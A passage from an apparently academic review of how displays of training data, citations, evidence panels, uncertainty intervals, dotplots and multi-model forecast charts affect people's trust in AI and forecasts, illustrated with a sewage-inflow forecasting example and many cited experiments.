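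Average trust was 3.2 out of 5 for the basic packet and 4.1 for the fuller one. After reading the basic packet, 3 of the 20 students would have used one of the models, compared with 16 after the fuller one. Both packets described the same models and gave the same accuracy figures.

The extra information may have settled reasonable doubts, since an expert who can't see what went into a model has good reason not to use it. But some of the increase in trust seems to have come from seeing more information of any kind. When the students sorted 27 kinds of information by importance for trust, they put measures of performance first and the input distributions near the top, but ranked knowing how the software had transformed the inputs 25th. Yet the diagram of those transformations raised trust about as much as the charts did. With only ten students per version, a moderate difference between the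 two could have gone unnoticed.

Drozdal and colleagues did not include a bad model, so they couldn't test whether the charts would make students reject one. More detail can increase trust even in a bad model. Correll, Havens and Nourani (2026) found in *"Trust Junk" Leads to Unjustified Support for Highly Discriminatory Predictive Models* that accurate but irrelevant information, much of it about the training data, made people follow a discriminatory model more.

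Showing people the training examples behind a particular prediction may work better. An example has a high influence on a prediction if removing it from the training data would change that prediction a lot. In *Effects of Influence on User Trust in Predictive Decision Making* (2019), people could check examples with high or low influence. This raised trust only when the examples were highly influential and the model performed well. A display with this effect helps people tell good models from poor ones. However, the aim of both this study and a companion paper, Zhou, Hu and colleagues' *Physiological Indicators for User Trust in Machine Learning with Influence Enhanced Fact-Checking*, was to increase trust, and did not include lowering it when the model is bad.

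For the sewage operator, such a display might list the three past nights that most affected the forecast of 140 million litres. If all three had rain like tonight's and inflows of 130 to 150 million litres, she would have a reason to believe the forecast. If they had gentle winter rain and tonight's is a summer thunderstorm, she would have a reason to doubt it. The list would depend on the night's weather, unlike a general description of the training data.

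### Sources beside a text

Language models usually learn from too much text for anyone to inspect, so designers often show sources for the answer instead. *Citations and Trust in LLM Generated Responses* (2025) found that people trusted AI answers with one or five citations more than answers with none, and that five citations raised trust no more than one. People trusted answers with random citations less than answers with valid ones, so they paid some attention to what was cited.

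In *Beyond "Made with AI"*, Zhang, Huang and colleagues (2026) tested a display that summarises the evidence for a text. They asked 81 people to rate three short texts, on silk, matcha and quantum computing, from 0 (completely fabricated) to 10 (completely factual). Some texts were true, and others were fluent but made up, with details such as a non-existent Chinese dynasty. Each person saw one text with no disclosure, one with a "Made with AI" banner, and one with a panel showing how much of the text had support, such as "5/5 Claims Verified".

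| Display | Average rating of false texts | Average rating of true texts | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| No disclosure | 6.28 | 5.78 | −0.50 |
| "Made with AI" banner | 5.04 | 6.70 | 1.66 |
| Evidence panel | 3.93 | 8.08 | 4.15 |

People could tell true texts from false ones only when they saw the disclosure panel, which lowered their ratings of false texts and raised their ratings of true ones.

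The banner was identical on true and false texts, so it gave readers no information for telling them apart. The difference of 1.66 may have come from the topics, or from people reading more carefully after a warning. Zhang and colleagues argue that such banners make people discount accurate text, and they cite experiments by Altay and Gilardi in which an AI label made even true headlines seem less accurate. Zhang and colleagues' own averages don't show this, since true texts scored higher with the banner than without it, but the topics were not evenly spread across the displays. For example, the only false text with an evidence panel was about matcha.

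The bigger limitation is that the panel was always right. The researchers gave every true text the highest signal and every false text the lowest, so participants never saw a middling score or a wrong one. If ratings depended only on the signal, a signal that was right with probability p would produce a difference of

4.15 × (2p − 1)

At 70% this gives 1.66, the same as the banner, and at 50% it gives nothing.

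The working version of the score was much less reliable. The software splits a text into claims, searches the web for each one, and gives more credit to reputable sites that contain the claim's distinctive words. It then has the language model answer the same question five times and lowers the score if the answers contradict one another. In a test on 200 AI-written answers, a randomly chosen true answer had only about a 54% chance of scoring higher than a randomly chosen false one, compared with 50% for guessing. One reason is that many web pages support popular misconceptions.

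The experiment therefore shows that people will use a trustworthy signal, but it does not show that they can recognise an untrustworthy one. It also used texts whose claims were already true or false. A forecast of tomorrow's inflow cannot be checked in advance, so a similar panel for forecasts could verify only the data and past performance behind them.

### A real number from the wrong place

Checking sources is hard even when all the files are available. Most of the 53 unsupported numbers that Alfaqeeh and colleagues found in papers by AI research agents were real values from the wrong place. One paper reported a result of 0.1000, a value that appears 24 times in the files, but the closest match was a configuration setting. Another reported a multiplier of 1.57, which was a timer reading in seconds.

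An obvious automatic check is to search the files for each reported number. This check found essentially all the supported numbers but also accepted 87–95% of the unsupported ones. If two-thirds of the numbers in a document are sound, only 68–70% of those that pass the check will be sound. Putting a green tick beside each number that passes would make the document look carefully verified while giving readers almost no help in deciding which numbers to believe.

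Alfaqeeh and colleagues built a stricter check that also compares the words around a number in the paper with the words attached to it in the files. To guard against coincidence, it repeats the search with slightly altered values, such as 0.4573 to 0.4593 for 0.4583, and certifies the original only if it matches better than all of them. Of the 85 numbers it certified, 78 were properly supported. However, it certified only about a third of all the supported numbers. A language model given the same evidence recognised far more of them but also accepted 19 of the 53 unsupported numbers, compared with 7 for the strict check.

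Nobody tested how readers respond to these ticks. A forecasting report could easily contain the same kind of error, such as quoting last year's accuracy for this year's model. The figure would be real and the link to its source would work, but a planner who relied on it would be judging the new model by the accuracy of the one it replaced.

### What specialists accept as evidence

Gopinath, Bosch and Holmström Olsson (2026), in *Rethinking Data Quality for AI-Driven Systems*, interviewed 16 people at nine organisations who develop AI or supply data for it. Nine of the 16 worked on cars and other safety-critical systems. They cared less about whether data looked clean than about whether someone could account for it.

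| Evidence they looked for | What it could mean for the inflow software |
|---|---|
| Lineage: a trail from a decision back through the model to the data | Engineers can find which gauges and years shaped the forecast |
| Ownership: someone responsible for the whole trail | One person answers for the data from gauge to forecast |
| Authenticity: whether data were observed or generated | The records show which storms were real and which were simulated |
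| Lawfulness: permission to use the data | The works may use the rainfall data it bought |
| Coverage: examples of the situations that matter | The training data include violent summer storms |

One engineer said that "any data without lineage is not trustable". Lineage lets someone investigate a bad forecast, though it doesn't make the data accurate. The lawfulness of the data affects whether a company can keep using a model, but not whether its forecasts are right. People don't always prefer real data. One interviewee trusted computer-generated depth measurements more than those from real sensors outdoors, because the sensors were unreliable. Another warned that generating many examples from a few real ones makes a dataset larger without covering new situations.

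Some teams use a model to check its own training data, because there are too many examples for people to inspect. They train the model, run it on the same data, and re-examine the examples where its answers differ most from the labels. This finds mistakes in the labels, but if the same mistake appears throughout, the model learns to repeat it and the check misses it.

Coverage is the hardest of these to judge from the data themselves. One interviewee analysed vehicle crashes using data recorded by hardware in the cars. The worst crashes destroy the hardware, so a team could have complete, correct records of 10,000 crashes and still lack the 10% that, by this person's estimate, include 95% of the fatal accidents. A sewage works has the same problem if its worst floods wash away the gauges, and collecting data for more winters won't solve it. Before trusting the software in a violent storm,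 the operator would need to find out which past storms left no readings.

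## How showing uncertainty in a forecast affects trust

The shaded band on the sewage operator's chart, from 115 to 170 million litres, shows uncertainty that would remain even with complete records of past storms. A chart showing only 140 million litres would look more definite, but the forecast would be no more accurate.

People who publish charts often leave uncertainty out. Garro, Wisbar and colleagues (2026), in *How Data Journalists Visualize Uncertainty*, looked through about 900 online news articles and found only 75 charts that explicitly showed uncertainty. They then held a workshop with 11 data journalists, who worried about the extra work, readers misunderstanding the chart, and losing a clear message. Earlier research they cite also describes a fear that showing uncertainty will damage credibility.

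### Five ways to show one forecast

Suppose the operator's band is a 90% prediction interval, and the works can handle 150 million litres once she has emptied the storm tank.

| Display | What she might see | What she can learn | What she can't learn |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single number | 140 million litres | The best guess | How far off it could be |
| Prediction interval | 115 to 170 million litres | Which outcomes are plausible | How likely the inflow is to exceed 150 million |
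| Fan chart | Bands that widen from now until morning | How uncertainty grows with time | How likely the whole night's curve is to stay inside the bands |
| Quantile dotplot | 20 dots, six of them above 150 million | The chance of exceeding 150 million, about 6 in 20 | The odds of very rare outcomes |
| Words | "Inflow will probably stay below 150 million" | Which outcome is more likely | Whether "probably" means 55% or 90% |

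Fygenson, Padilla and Matzen (2026) point out in *Mixed Uncertainty in One View* that when a forecast shows only a single number, readers add their own doubts, which can differ widely between readers.

The interval gives everyone the same range, but readers have to calculate a probability from it. If the errors above the forecast follow a bell curve, the top of a 90% interval lies 1.64 standard deviations above the middle. Here that distance is 30 million litres, so one standard deviation is about 18 million, and the chance of more than 150 million litres is about 29%. Anyone can count six dots without doing this calculation, which few people would do on a night shift.

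People may also remember data better when it is shown as dots. In *Correcting Misperceptions at a Glance*, Markant, Sah and colleagues (2025) showed people data on the political views of the opposing party, rather than a forecast. People who saw the average with every response as a dot later recalled the data more accurately than those who saw the average with an interval.

A fan chart places intervals along a time axis. *Mundus vult decipi, ergo decipiatur* (2021) describes election fan charts whose shaded area widens towards election day. If an overnight forecast has a 90% interval for each hour, the chance that every hour's outcome falls within its interval is lower than 90%. For eight hours with independent errors, it would be 0.9⁸, or 43%. Errors tend to persist from hour to hour, so the true chance would be higher than 43%, but the chart doesn't show it. The paper also warns that these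 displays depend on estimating the uncertainty adequately, which unforeseen events make difficult.

Readers often want more information than an uncertainty band provides. Karagappa, Kaur Betz and colleagues (2024), in *Enhancing Uncertainty Communication in Time Series Predictions*, asked 31 people from health authorities, medicine and neuroscience to estimate probabilities from charts with overlapping bands, blurred bands or circles of varying size. In about a third of the tasks, participants said they lacked information they needed. Some wanted to know how the interval related to probability, and others wanted to know about the model.

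People also easily confuse a prediction interval with a confidence interval, which usually describes an average. If researchers drew many samples and calculated a 95% confidence interval from each, about 19 in 20 of those intervals would contain the true average. The confidence interval for the average inflow on nights like this one might be 136 to 144 million litres, but tonight's inflow could easily fall outside it.

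### Checking a 90% interval

The operator can check the 90% label on her band by recording whether each night's inflow fell inside the interval that the software gave beforehand. The share of nights when it did is the interval's coverage. Over 50 nights, a true 90% interval should contain about 45 outcomes, and it would contain 40 or fewer only about 2% of the time. A count of 40 or fewer is therefore a good reason to doubt the label. A higher count is only weak evidence that the label is right, because an interval that covers just 80% of outcomes would also contain more than 40 about 44% of the time.

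A forecast interval can have good coverage overall but poor coverage when it matters. If one night in seven is stormy, and the interval contains the outcome on 95% of calm nights but only 60% of stormy ones, its overall coverage is 90%. The operator should therefore measure coverage on stormy nights separately.

Coverage also says nothing about whether the interval is narrow enough to be useful. Software could reach 90% by giving an absurdly wide range nine nights out of ten and an absurdly narrow one on the tenth. Forecasters therefore often use a score that penalises both width and misses, where lower is better:

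interval score = width + (2/α) × distance of the outcome outside the interval

For a 90% interval, α is 0.1, so each million litres by which the outcome misses the interval adds 20 points. The operator's band scores 55 if the outcome falls inside it and 455 if only 95 million litres arrive. If it misses by 20 million litres on one night in ten, its average score is 95. A band from 60 to 220 million litres might never miss, but it would score 160 every night.

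Some events happen too rarely to check whether forecasts of them are well calibrated. Fifty US presidential elections, for example, take 200 years. Gelman, Hullman and colleagues (2020) argue in *Information, incentives, and goals in election forecasts* that when calibration is this hard to evaluate, incentives may affect how much uncertainty forecasters state. For instance, forecasters might widen their intervals to avoid embarrassment or narrow them to get attention.

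### Candour or lack of skill

A wide range can make a reader trust the forecaster more, for being honest about what nobody can know, or less, because the reader suspects that a better forecaster would have given a definite answer. That suspicion is fair if another forecaster gives narrower ranges that contain the outcome just as often, but not if the alternative is a single number with the same errors and no range.

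LeClerc and Joslyn (2011), in *The Effects of the Use of Uncertainty Estimates on Weather-Related Decision-Making*, suggest that a range could also increase trust by making a forecast less likely to look wrong. For example, if 125 million litres arrive, a forecast of 140 million looks wrong, but 115 to 170 million looks right.

The evidence from weather forecasts mostly favours showing uncertainty. In *Uncertainty Forecasts Improve Weather-Related Decisions and Attenuate the Effects of Forecast Error*, Joslyn and LeClerc (2012) had participants decide each night whether to spend money from a virtual budget on salting a town's roads. Participants lost money if they left the roads unsalted and the roads froze. According to a summary in *Uncertain About Uncertainty*, those who saw the probability of freezing made more accurate decisions and trusted the forecast more than those who saw only a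 single predicted low temperature for the night.

Giving the probability of freezing improves decisions because it adds information that the forecast low lacks. A low of 34°F could mean a 20% chance of freezing on a settled night and a 45% chance on a changeable one. Joslyn's later summary of this research, *Uncertainty Information & Non-Expert Decisions* (2021), reports that people seem to understand that all forecasts are uncertain and find those that acknowledge it more plausible. The benefits did not depend on higher education. But Joslyn also stresses that the numbers must suit the decision, and a probability of freezing suits road salting unusually well.

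False alarms give people a reason to ignore later warnings, but they are easier to excuse when the forecast gave a probability, such as a 30% chance of ice. LeClerc and Joslyn (2015), in *The Cry Wolf Effect and Weather‐Related Decision Making*, added a decision aid to the salting task and varied how often it recommended salt on nights that stayed above freezing. Very high and very low false-alarm rates both led to worse decisions, while a slightly lower rate made no significant difference. Adding a probability to the forecast improved people's decisions and their willingness to follow the advice.

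Revising a forecast may also reduce trust. If the software lowers its forecast from 140 to 120 million litres during the evening, the new figure is probably more accurate, but the operator may doubt it because the previous one didn't hold. If the first forecast had included a range of 115 to 170 million, she would already have known that 120 million was possible. Evidence on whether such revisions reduce trust is mixed, and a revision may even alert people to uncertainty they had overlooked.

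Organisations may tolerate uncertainty better than forecasters fear. *Communicating uncertainty in seasonal and interannual climate forecasts in Europe* describes a small survey of people interested in such forecasts, who reported a relatively high tolerance of uncertainty and false alarms. This tolerance was self-reported, however, and the paper warns that some decision-makers may disregard openly uncertain information.

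### Trust over ten elections

Yang, Mortenson and colleagues (2024), in *In Dice We Trust*, studied how trust holds up when some forecasts miss. In three experiments, a total of 498 people each went through ten simulated US presidential elections on a realistic forecast website. They saw a final forecast before each election and learned the winner afterwards. The website's headline took one of four forms:

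| Display | How it showed the forecast |
|---|---|
| Text | A sentence such as "Davis wins 85 in 100 outcomes", with a 95% interval for electoral votes |
| Quantile dotplot | 100 dots, each standing for one equally likely outcome |
| Intervals | Shaded ranges of electoral votes for each candidate |
| Animation | Balls that fell through a board of pegs and piled up into a dotplot |

After each election, participants rated how accurate, reliable and trustworthy the website was, and chose which display to use for the next election. Trust stayed highest for text and dotplots over the ten elections, substantially higher than for the intervals and the animation.

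This may be because text and dotplots gave the chance of winning directly. A range of 234 to 388 electoral votes shows that a candidate could finish on either side of the 270 needed to win, but readers have to judge the chance of winning from the shading.

All four displays showed uncertainty, so the experiments didn't test whether hiding it would have preserved more trust. To correct for people's tendency to treat a 71% chance as nearly certain, Yang and colleagues showed some participants distributions about 1.5 to 2 times as wide as the model's, with a note explaining why. The extra width could have raised trust by seeming candid or lowered it by suggesting a lack of skill. On average, it had little or no effect on trust, although opposite reactions may have cancelled out.

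Trust depended much more on whether the favourite won and on participants' party loyalties. Losing trust after an upset was a mistake here. Each participant saw ten election forecasts, which gave one candidate a 5%, 15%, 25% and so on up to 95% chance of winning. If those probabilities were correct, the favourite should lose 2.5 of the ten elections on average, and participants saw it lose two. The researchers had also chosen the outcomes so that every forecast did about equally well on a standard measure of the distance between the forecast distribution and the result, so people were reacting more to luck than to forecast quality. Marking the result on the original forecast, to show that it had been among the possibilities, made little difference.

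Northwestern University's *Building Informative and Trustworthy Election Forecasts* (2024) describes people's choice of display as behavioural trust. Choosing a display is a weaker test of trust than acting on the forecast, because someone may choose a display just because it is easy to read. Even so, Yang and colleagues found that people's stated trust in a display did not match their choices.

### Nurses who read the peak instead of the width

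Rollwagen, Schiller and colleagues (2026) reported in *Communicating Uncertainty in AI-Supported Nurse Scheduling* that uncertainty made hospital staff less confident in their decisions. The 16 participants were 12 ward managers or assistant managers and four nurses. They used software that forecast how much care patients would need and how many staff would be absent over the next 30 days. Each participant tried three versions of the software. The first showed the forecast as plain lines, the second added 95% prediction intervals with a short explanation of them, and the third also compared earlier forecasts with what had happened.

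The scores below range from 0 to 1 and combine the share of named days that were correct with the share of correct days that people named.

| Version | Decision confidence (1 to 7) | Finding days that needed action | Finding days with the most certain care forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain lines | 5.00 | 0.96 | Not asked |
| Intervals | 3.94 | 0.94 | 0.38 |
| Intervals and past performance | 4.44 | 0.94 | 0.28 |

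Only the fall from 5.00 to 3.94 was statistically significant. Ratings of trust in the software did not differ significantly between versions, so participants seem to have doubted their own decisions more than they doubted the software.

Neither candour nor lack of skill explains this very well. Many participants misunderstood the intervals. When asked for the most uncertain day, they often chose the day when the band reached its highest point instead of the day when it was widest, despite the written explanation. Others understood the band but saw no use for it, and one asked, "what do I do with the uncertainty??" Another participant suggested planning spare staff for days when absences were hard to predict.

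With 16 people, the study could have missed moderate changes in trust. The researchers drew the intervals by hand to suit the questions, so nobody can check whether the staff's lower confidence matched the real quality of the forecasts. The version with past performance always came last, so the partial recovery in confidence may just reflect practice, and one participant mentioned feeling more confident by the third attempt.

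### Less accurate but no less honest

The clearest attempt to separate candour from skill used maps of existing data, not forecasts. In *The Impact of Uncertainty Visualization on Trust in Thematic Maps*, Srivastava, Lei and colleagues (2026) asked 161 people to rate six maps of the United States on 12 adjectives, such as "accurate" and "honest". Each map used a circle on each state to show data on a topic such as housing or crime. For 79 participants, the circles had fuzzier edges where the data were less certain.

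People who saw fuzzy circles had 63% lower odds of giving a higher trust rating. Their ratings fell further as more states became uncertain. Trust in maps where most states had low uncertainty did not differ significantly from trust in plain maps, though the estimate was too imprecise to rule out a moderate loss of trust.

Ratings for "error-free", "correct" and "accurate" fell the most, while those for "honest" and "fair" showed no significant change. People doubted the data, but showing the uncertainty had no visible effect on their view of the mapmaker's integrity.

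The lower ratings were also partly correct. According to the legend, fuzzier circles meant smaller or more variable samples, and a map of such data is less likely to be error-free. People who saw plain maps knew that the data came from samples but couldn't tell how good the samples were. Because the researchers had invented the uncertainty levels, the experiment can't show which group's ratings were more accurate.

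### What gig drivers did with a range

*Missing Pieces* followed 51 drivers in four American cities as they made real decisions about when to work. They used a tool that recommended a schedule and estimated their earnings from past data, and they could use it for seven days within a two-week period. The ranges for estimated earnings ran from the 10th to the 90th percentile of past earnings.

| Estimate shown | Trust before use (1 to 5) | Estimated reliance after a disappointing day (0 to 1) |
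|---|---|---|
| One figure for the week | 3.34 | 0.32 |
| One figure for each day | 3.63 | 0.60 |
| A range for the week | 4.18 | 0.50 |
| A range with hedged wording | 3.37 | 0.59 |

Showing a range for weekly earnings instead of a single figure significantly raised initial trust, which supports being open about uncertainty. But this gain disappeared when the text described what "a driver following this schedule" would earn on average instead of what "you will earn". By the end of the study, trust did not differ significantly between the groups.

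Drivers who saw daily figures or hedged ranges were significantly more likely to keep using the tool than those who saw one weekly figure, even though they did not trust it more. The hedge may have given them more realistic expectations. However, the measure of reliance counted anyone who missed the next day's survey as not relying on the tool, and only 33 of the 51 drivers finished. With about 13 drivers in each group, a few people who quit for unrelated reasons could have changed the result.

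In interviews, three of the four drivers who had seen a range paid particular attention to its optimistic end instead of taking the whole range equally seriously. One lost trust because the pessimistic figure seemed impossibly low, although a tenth of past earnings had been below it.

Drivers also trusted the tool more on days when they earned at least as much as it had estimated. This trust only partly reflects accuracy, because an estimate far below what a driver earns is also wrong. A tool could therefore gain trust by underestimating earnings.

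### When lower confidence is right

Less confidence is an improvement if people were too confident before. Suppose the sewage operator can call in an extra crew for £2,000 to prevent a spill that would cost £10,000. The crew is worth calling if the chance of more than 150 million litres exceeds 20% (£2,000/£10,000).

A forecast of 140 million is below the limit, so if she saw only that number, she might feel sure that she doesn't need the crew. The dotplot shows a 30% chance of exceeding the limit, so she should call them. Calling them lowers her expected cost from £3,000 to £2,000. Yet she should now feel less sure that her decision will turn out to be right, because there is a 70% chance that the crew will have nothing to do. She has no reason to trust the software more or less, since the forecast is the same.

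A study that measured only her confidence would count the dotplot as a failure. Much of the evidence on uncertainty has this problem because it concerns feelings. The map experiment collected only ratings. The nurse study did test whether people could find the days that needed action, but they could do this almost perfectly from plain lines, so the intervals could hardly improve their performance. The road-salting experiments are more informative because poor decisions cost participants money from their budgets.

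Evidence about wording also consists largely of ratings. *Is there a middle ground in communicating uncertainty in election forecasts* (2020) describes work by van der Bles and others in which a vague sentence, such as one saying the true value could be higher or lower, affected trust more than a numerical range did. Garro and colleagues cite evidence that ranges do not reduce trust, while verbal statements of uncertainty can slightly reduce perceived reliability. The vague sentence is also less useful for decisions, since the operator can't compare "could be higher" with a limit of 150 million litres.

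Uncertainty can also lead people to put off a decision. *Communicating uncertainty about facts, numbers and science* describes a hypothetical choice that Tversky and Shafir gave to students. Those who did not know whether they had passed an exam were much less likely to book a holiday than those who knew, and were willing to pay to postpone the choice. Waiting is sensible if better information is coming, such as a radar update in an hour, but dangerous if the operator waits until it is too late to empty the tank.

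Designers can change people's decisions by showing a different interval for the same forecast. Fygenson and colleagues cite experiments in which people took more precautions when they saw a 95% interval than when they saw a 50% interval. People may have acted whenever the interval crossed a danger line, which happens more often with a wider interval. If an operator does this, the choice of interval partly determines how often she empties the tank.

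### Two kinds of doubt in one chart

If a gauge fails and the forecast's uncertainty interval doesn't widen, a forecaster who knows about the fault can add a label beside the interval with their own judgment, such as "low confidence". This label expresses doubt about the forecast as a whole, including its stated uncertainty, unlike the numerical confidence scores that Rechkemmer and Yin tested. *Uncertain About Uncertainty* combined such labels with quantile dotplots, and in August 2026 Fygenson and colleagues extended the idea to line charts.

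In three experiments, 922 members of the general public played the role of electricity grid operators during high fire danger. Each chart showed the wind speed over the past hour and a 50% interval for the next hour. Participants had to decide whether to switch off a circuit in case the wind exceeded 50 miles per hour and started a fire. A correct decision earned 5 cents, switching off always cost 2 cents, and leaving the circuit on in dangerous wind cost 10 cents.

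If p is the chance of dangerous wind, switching off earns 5p − 2 cents on average, and leaving the circuit on earns 5(1 − p) − 10p. Switching off is therefore better when

5p − 2 > 5 − 15p, or p > 0.35

In the first experiment, "low confidence" made people more likely to switch off when the charted chance was 25%, and less likely to do so when it was 50% or 75%. In each case, it moved them away from the choice that paid best on average. "High confidence" made little difference except at a charted chance of 95%, where it made people slightly more likely to switch off.

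Distrust of the chart can justify either of these changes, but not both in the same person. Someone who distrusts a charted probability should move it towards what they would have guessed without the chart. If that guess is above the 35% threshold, a charted 25% may rise past the threshold, but a charted 50% can't fall below it. If the guess is below 35%, only the charted 50% can cross the threshold. Each change may have been sensible for the person who made it, but the overall pattern looks more like people becoming unsure what to do, which is how Fygenson and colleagues interpret it.

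The confidence label was uninformative because the outcomes matched the charted probabilities regardless of the forecaster's confidence. Participants could not have known this, because they learned their total bonus only at the end. In real use, forecasts labeled low-confidence should be wrong more often, so reacting to the label could help. The experiments also can't show how professionals would respond. In earlier work on a similar task, grid operators tolerated much less risk than the public.

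The other two experiments replaced or supplemented the words with visual signals. Traffic-light colours worked about as well as text, both as icons below the chart and as the colour of the band. So did blurred icons and a band that became more transparent as confidence fell. Transparent icons and a dark, foggy outline around the band had less consistent effects, changing decisions more when the charted risk was low than when it was high. "Medium confidence" did not consistently differ from "high", so a third level may add clutter for little benefit.

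Colours affected decisions much as text did, but participants strongly associated them with danger as well as uncertainty. A red band on an inflow chart could lead the operator to prepare for a flood when the forecaster meant only that a gauge had failed.

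## How multiple forecasts, clarity and visual polish affect trust

A designer can also show uncertainty without a band or a label by plotting several models' forecasts on one chart. If eight models' forecasts for tonight's inflow range from 118 to 163 million litres, the sewage operator can see that they differ even if she doesn't understand a 90% interval.

Models disagree partly because the people who build them make different assumptions. *Predictive performance of international COVID-19 mortality forecasting models* reports that models largely agreed about the summer of 2020 but diverged for the following autumn and winter, probably because their assumptions about seasonality differed. An average of those forecasts would have hidden from health officials that the effect of the seasons was uncertain.

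### What readers take from several lines

In *Examining Interpretation Strategies for Multiple Forecast Visualizations with Two and Four Forecasts*, Padilla, Fygenson and colleagues (2026) ran two experiments, with 500 participants each, on how people combine forecasts. Many people averaged the forecasts by eye. Others picked the forecast they thought most likely and ignored the rest, and some relied on visual features, such as the point where two forecasts crossed.

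Averaging several forecasts by eye is a good habit if the models are about equally accurate, because their errors partly cancel out. Picking one forecast loses this benefit and makes sense only if the reader knows which model has the best record. The point where forecast lines cross is just a result of how the chart is drawn, and the outcome there may be quite unlikely.

Readers could also mistake the share of lines above a level for the probability of exceeding it. If two of the eight models forecast more than 150 million litres, the most the works can handle, that doesn't mean the chance of exceeding capacity is 25%. Each line is one model's best guess, and the true figure may lie outside all eight. Readers can count the dots in a quantile dotplot this way because the dots represent equally likely outcomes.

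Agreement between models is reassuring only if they could easily have disagreed. Suppose *k* models are equally accurate, with a typical error of σ, and the errors of any two models have a correlation of ρ. If none of them runs too high or too low on average, then

typical error of the average = σ√(ρ + (1 − ρ)/k)

typical spread of the lines around their average = σ√(1 − ρ)

If nine models are each typically off by 10 million litres and their errors are independent, their lines on a chart spread by 10 million litres around their average, and the average is typically off by only 3.3 million. If the errors instead have a correlation of 0.75, because the models use the same radar and were trained on the same winters, the lines spread by only 5 million litres, but the average is typically off by 8.8 million. A chart of the correlated forecasts shows closer agreement even though their average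 is less accurate. Adding 91 more models of the same kind would reduce the average's typical error only to 8.7 million litres.

Models can share overconfidence as well as errors. *A retrospective assessment of COVID-19 model performance in the USA* found that 16 of 22 models failed a test of whether outcomes matched their stated probabilities, and that most modellers had substantially understated the uncertainty. Someone who saw narrow ranges from most of these models might have taken them as a sign that the epidemic was predictable.

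### Where more lines stop helping

Padilla, Fygenson and colleagues (2022), in *Multiple Forecast Visualizations (MFVs)*, tested how the number of forecast lines on a chart affects trust. In November 2021, they showed 200 US residents real forecasts of COVID-19 deaths. Each person saw 16 charts in random order: one with a single median line, one with a 95% interval, and 14 with forecasts from 2 to 15 models. Participants rated each chart's trustworthiness from 0 to 100 and predicted whether deaths would rise, fall or stay the same over the next two weeks (they fell by 32%).

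The table compares some of the charts with the 95% interval. The last column uses a scale on which "increase" is 1, "stay the same" is 0 and "decrease" is −1, so a positive number means answers were closer to what happened.

| Chart | Trust compared with the interval | Shift towards the right answer |
|---|---|---|
| Single median line | −10.5 | 0.00 |
| 2 models | −35.9 | 0.12 |
| 4 models | −25.3 | −0.05 |
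| 5 models | −26.4 | 0.68 |
| 6 models | −22.4 | 0.19 |
| 9 models | −19.5 | 0.54 |
| 15 models | −18.6 | 0.49 |

People most trusted the charts showing an interval or a single line, but those charts were among the worst for predicting the trend. Among the charts with several models, trust rose with the number of lines and then levelled off. Padilla and colleagues combined this experiment with a second one and put the plateau at 6 to 9 lines for trust and 5 to 7 for predicting the trend.

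The trust result is more convincing than the accuracy result. All the charts concerned the same two weeks, so "accuracy" means guessing one outcome. Someone could read the median line correctly and still answer wrongly because the line pointed the wrong way. The jump between four and five models also suggests it mattered which model the researchers added, not just how many there were.

The second experiment, with 299 people, used forecasts that lay closer together. Trust levelled off after seven lines when the chart included an unusually optimistic forecast, and after five when it included an unusually pessimistic one. Without an extreme forecast, trust showed no clear plateau. Crowded lines were also hard to tell apart. When asked to count the lines, 91–99% of people came within one of the right number when there were eight, but only 29–39% did when there were 15. The best number of lines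 therefore depends on how far apart they are.

In their explanations, about 14% of people said they trusted charts more when they showed more models, while 6% said they trusted them less, often because the many lines confused them. About 17% relied on what they already believed about the pandemic, and some of them distrusted any forecast that contradicted those beliefs. If a chart has many lines, such readers could pick the one that matches what they already believe.

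In a third experiment, 800 people saw the same shaded band labelled as a 25%, 50%, 95% or 99% interval. Average trust was 51, 53, 70 and 67, respectively. Padilla and colleagues were concerned that people trusted the 25% interval so much, but a 25% interval can be correctly labelled. If the errors follow a bell curve, changing the label on the same band from 95% to 25% means the typical error is about six times as large. The forecast is then far less useful, so trust should fall, but there is no reason for it to fall in proportion to the label.

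### Choosing lines and fading them

Some forecast collections contain dozens of models, so designers have to leave some out or merge them. In *Striking a Balance*, Zou, Wu and colleagues (2024) compared ways of doing this in two experiments, with 695 and 389 people. The charts used 24 to 44 real COVID-19 forecasts from each of five dates but did not name the disease. Participants clicked on the chart to predict deaths in four weeks and marked a range of possible outcomes. They then saw the true figure and rated their surprise.

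The best design showed eight lines. Software sorted the forecasts into eight groups by where they ended and drew one from each group. Compared with people who saw every forecast, people who saw the eight lines made errors about 16% smaller in the first experiment and 11% smaller in the second, though the second improvement only just reached statistical significance. They were also about 9 points less surprised on a 100-point scale.

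This method makes outliers more prominent, because a forecast that stands alone gets its own line while a dozen similar forecasts share one. That may have helped here, since most forecasts were close to the outcome on only one of the five dates. When most models are right, the method could make an unlikely outcome look more plausible than it is.

Trust ratings differed little between designs. Zou and colleagues still recommend intervals or similar summaries if the main goal is to gain trust, although their evidence for this is mixed. With one design that merged similar paths, people more often chose ranges that contained the outcome, largely because they chose wider ranges. But they rated this design less trustworthy and less accurate than the chart that showed every line.

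*Seeing Through the Forecast Clutter* (Zou, Wu and colleagues, August 2026) used temperature forecasts from 22 climate models. Its first experiment recruited 480 people to test whether readers could recognise how the forecasts were distributed: evenly, in two clusters, in a bell shape, or as in the original data. People who saw all 22 lines usually did better than those who saw intervals. People who saw nine lines also tended to do better, though less consistently. Intervals led many people to assume a bell shape. The answer options were small line charts, which may have favoured people who had seen lines.

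For the second experiment, the researchers recruited 900 people and made some of the nine lines thinner or fainter. This hardly affected how well people recognised the distribution, so designers could use thickness or faintness to convey something else, such as a model's past accuracy. But when the outermost lines were very faint, people tended to choose a lower upper limit for the temperature. Only 2% said they couldn't see the faintest lines, so most people seem to have seen them and given them less weight.

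In the study, a line was bolder if many other forecasts ended near it. If a forecaster did this with models that share data, the chart would emphasise any error they shared and fade a model that avoided it. It would be safer to base boldness on each model's past accuracy or its independence from the others. The study didn't measure trust, so we don't know whether people would trust a chart with weighted lines more or less than a plain one.

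Designers can also combine lines with an interval. *Ensemble forecasts of COVID-19 activity to support Australia's pandemic response* describes how forecasters drew a few randomly chosen paths over their intervals. This helped stop officials from mistaking the edge of an interval for a predicted path.

### Clear charts and trust in the data

*Vistrust* (Elhamdadi, Stefkovics and colleagues, 2023) divides trust in a chart in two ways. Trust can rest on judgments, such as whether the chart is accurate, or on feelings, such as whether it is attractive. It can also concern how the chart is drawn or the data behind it. For example, someone might trust a weather service's rainfall data but think a chart of it exaggerates small changes.

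They tested this framework on charts of past data and collected 543 valid responses from US adults. Each person saw a bar chart or a line chart that was simple, moderate or complex. The complex charts divided the data into six categories instead of two. Half of the charts were about COVID-19 and half were about crop diseases in Croatia, but both sets used the same numbers.

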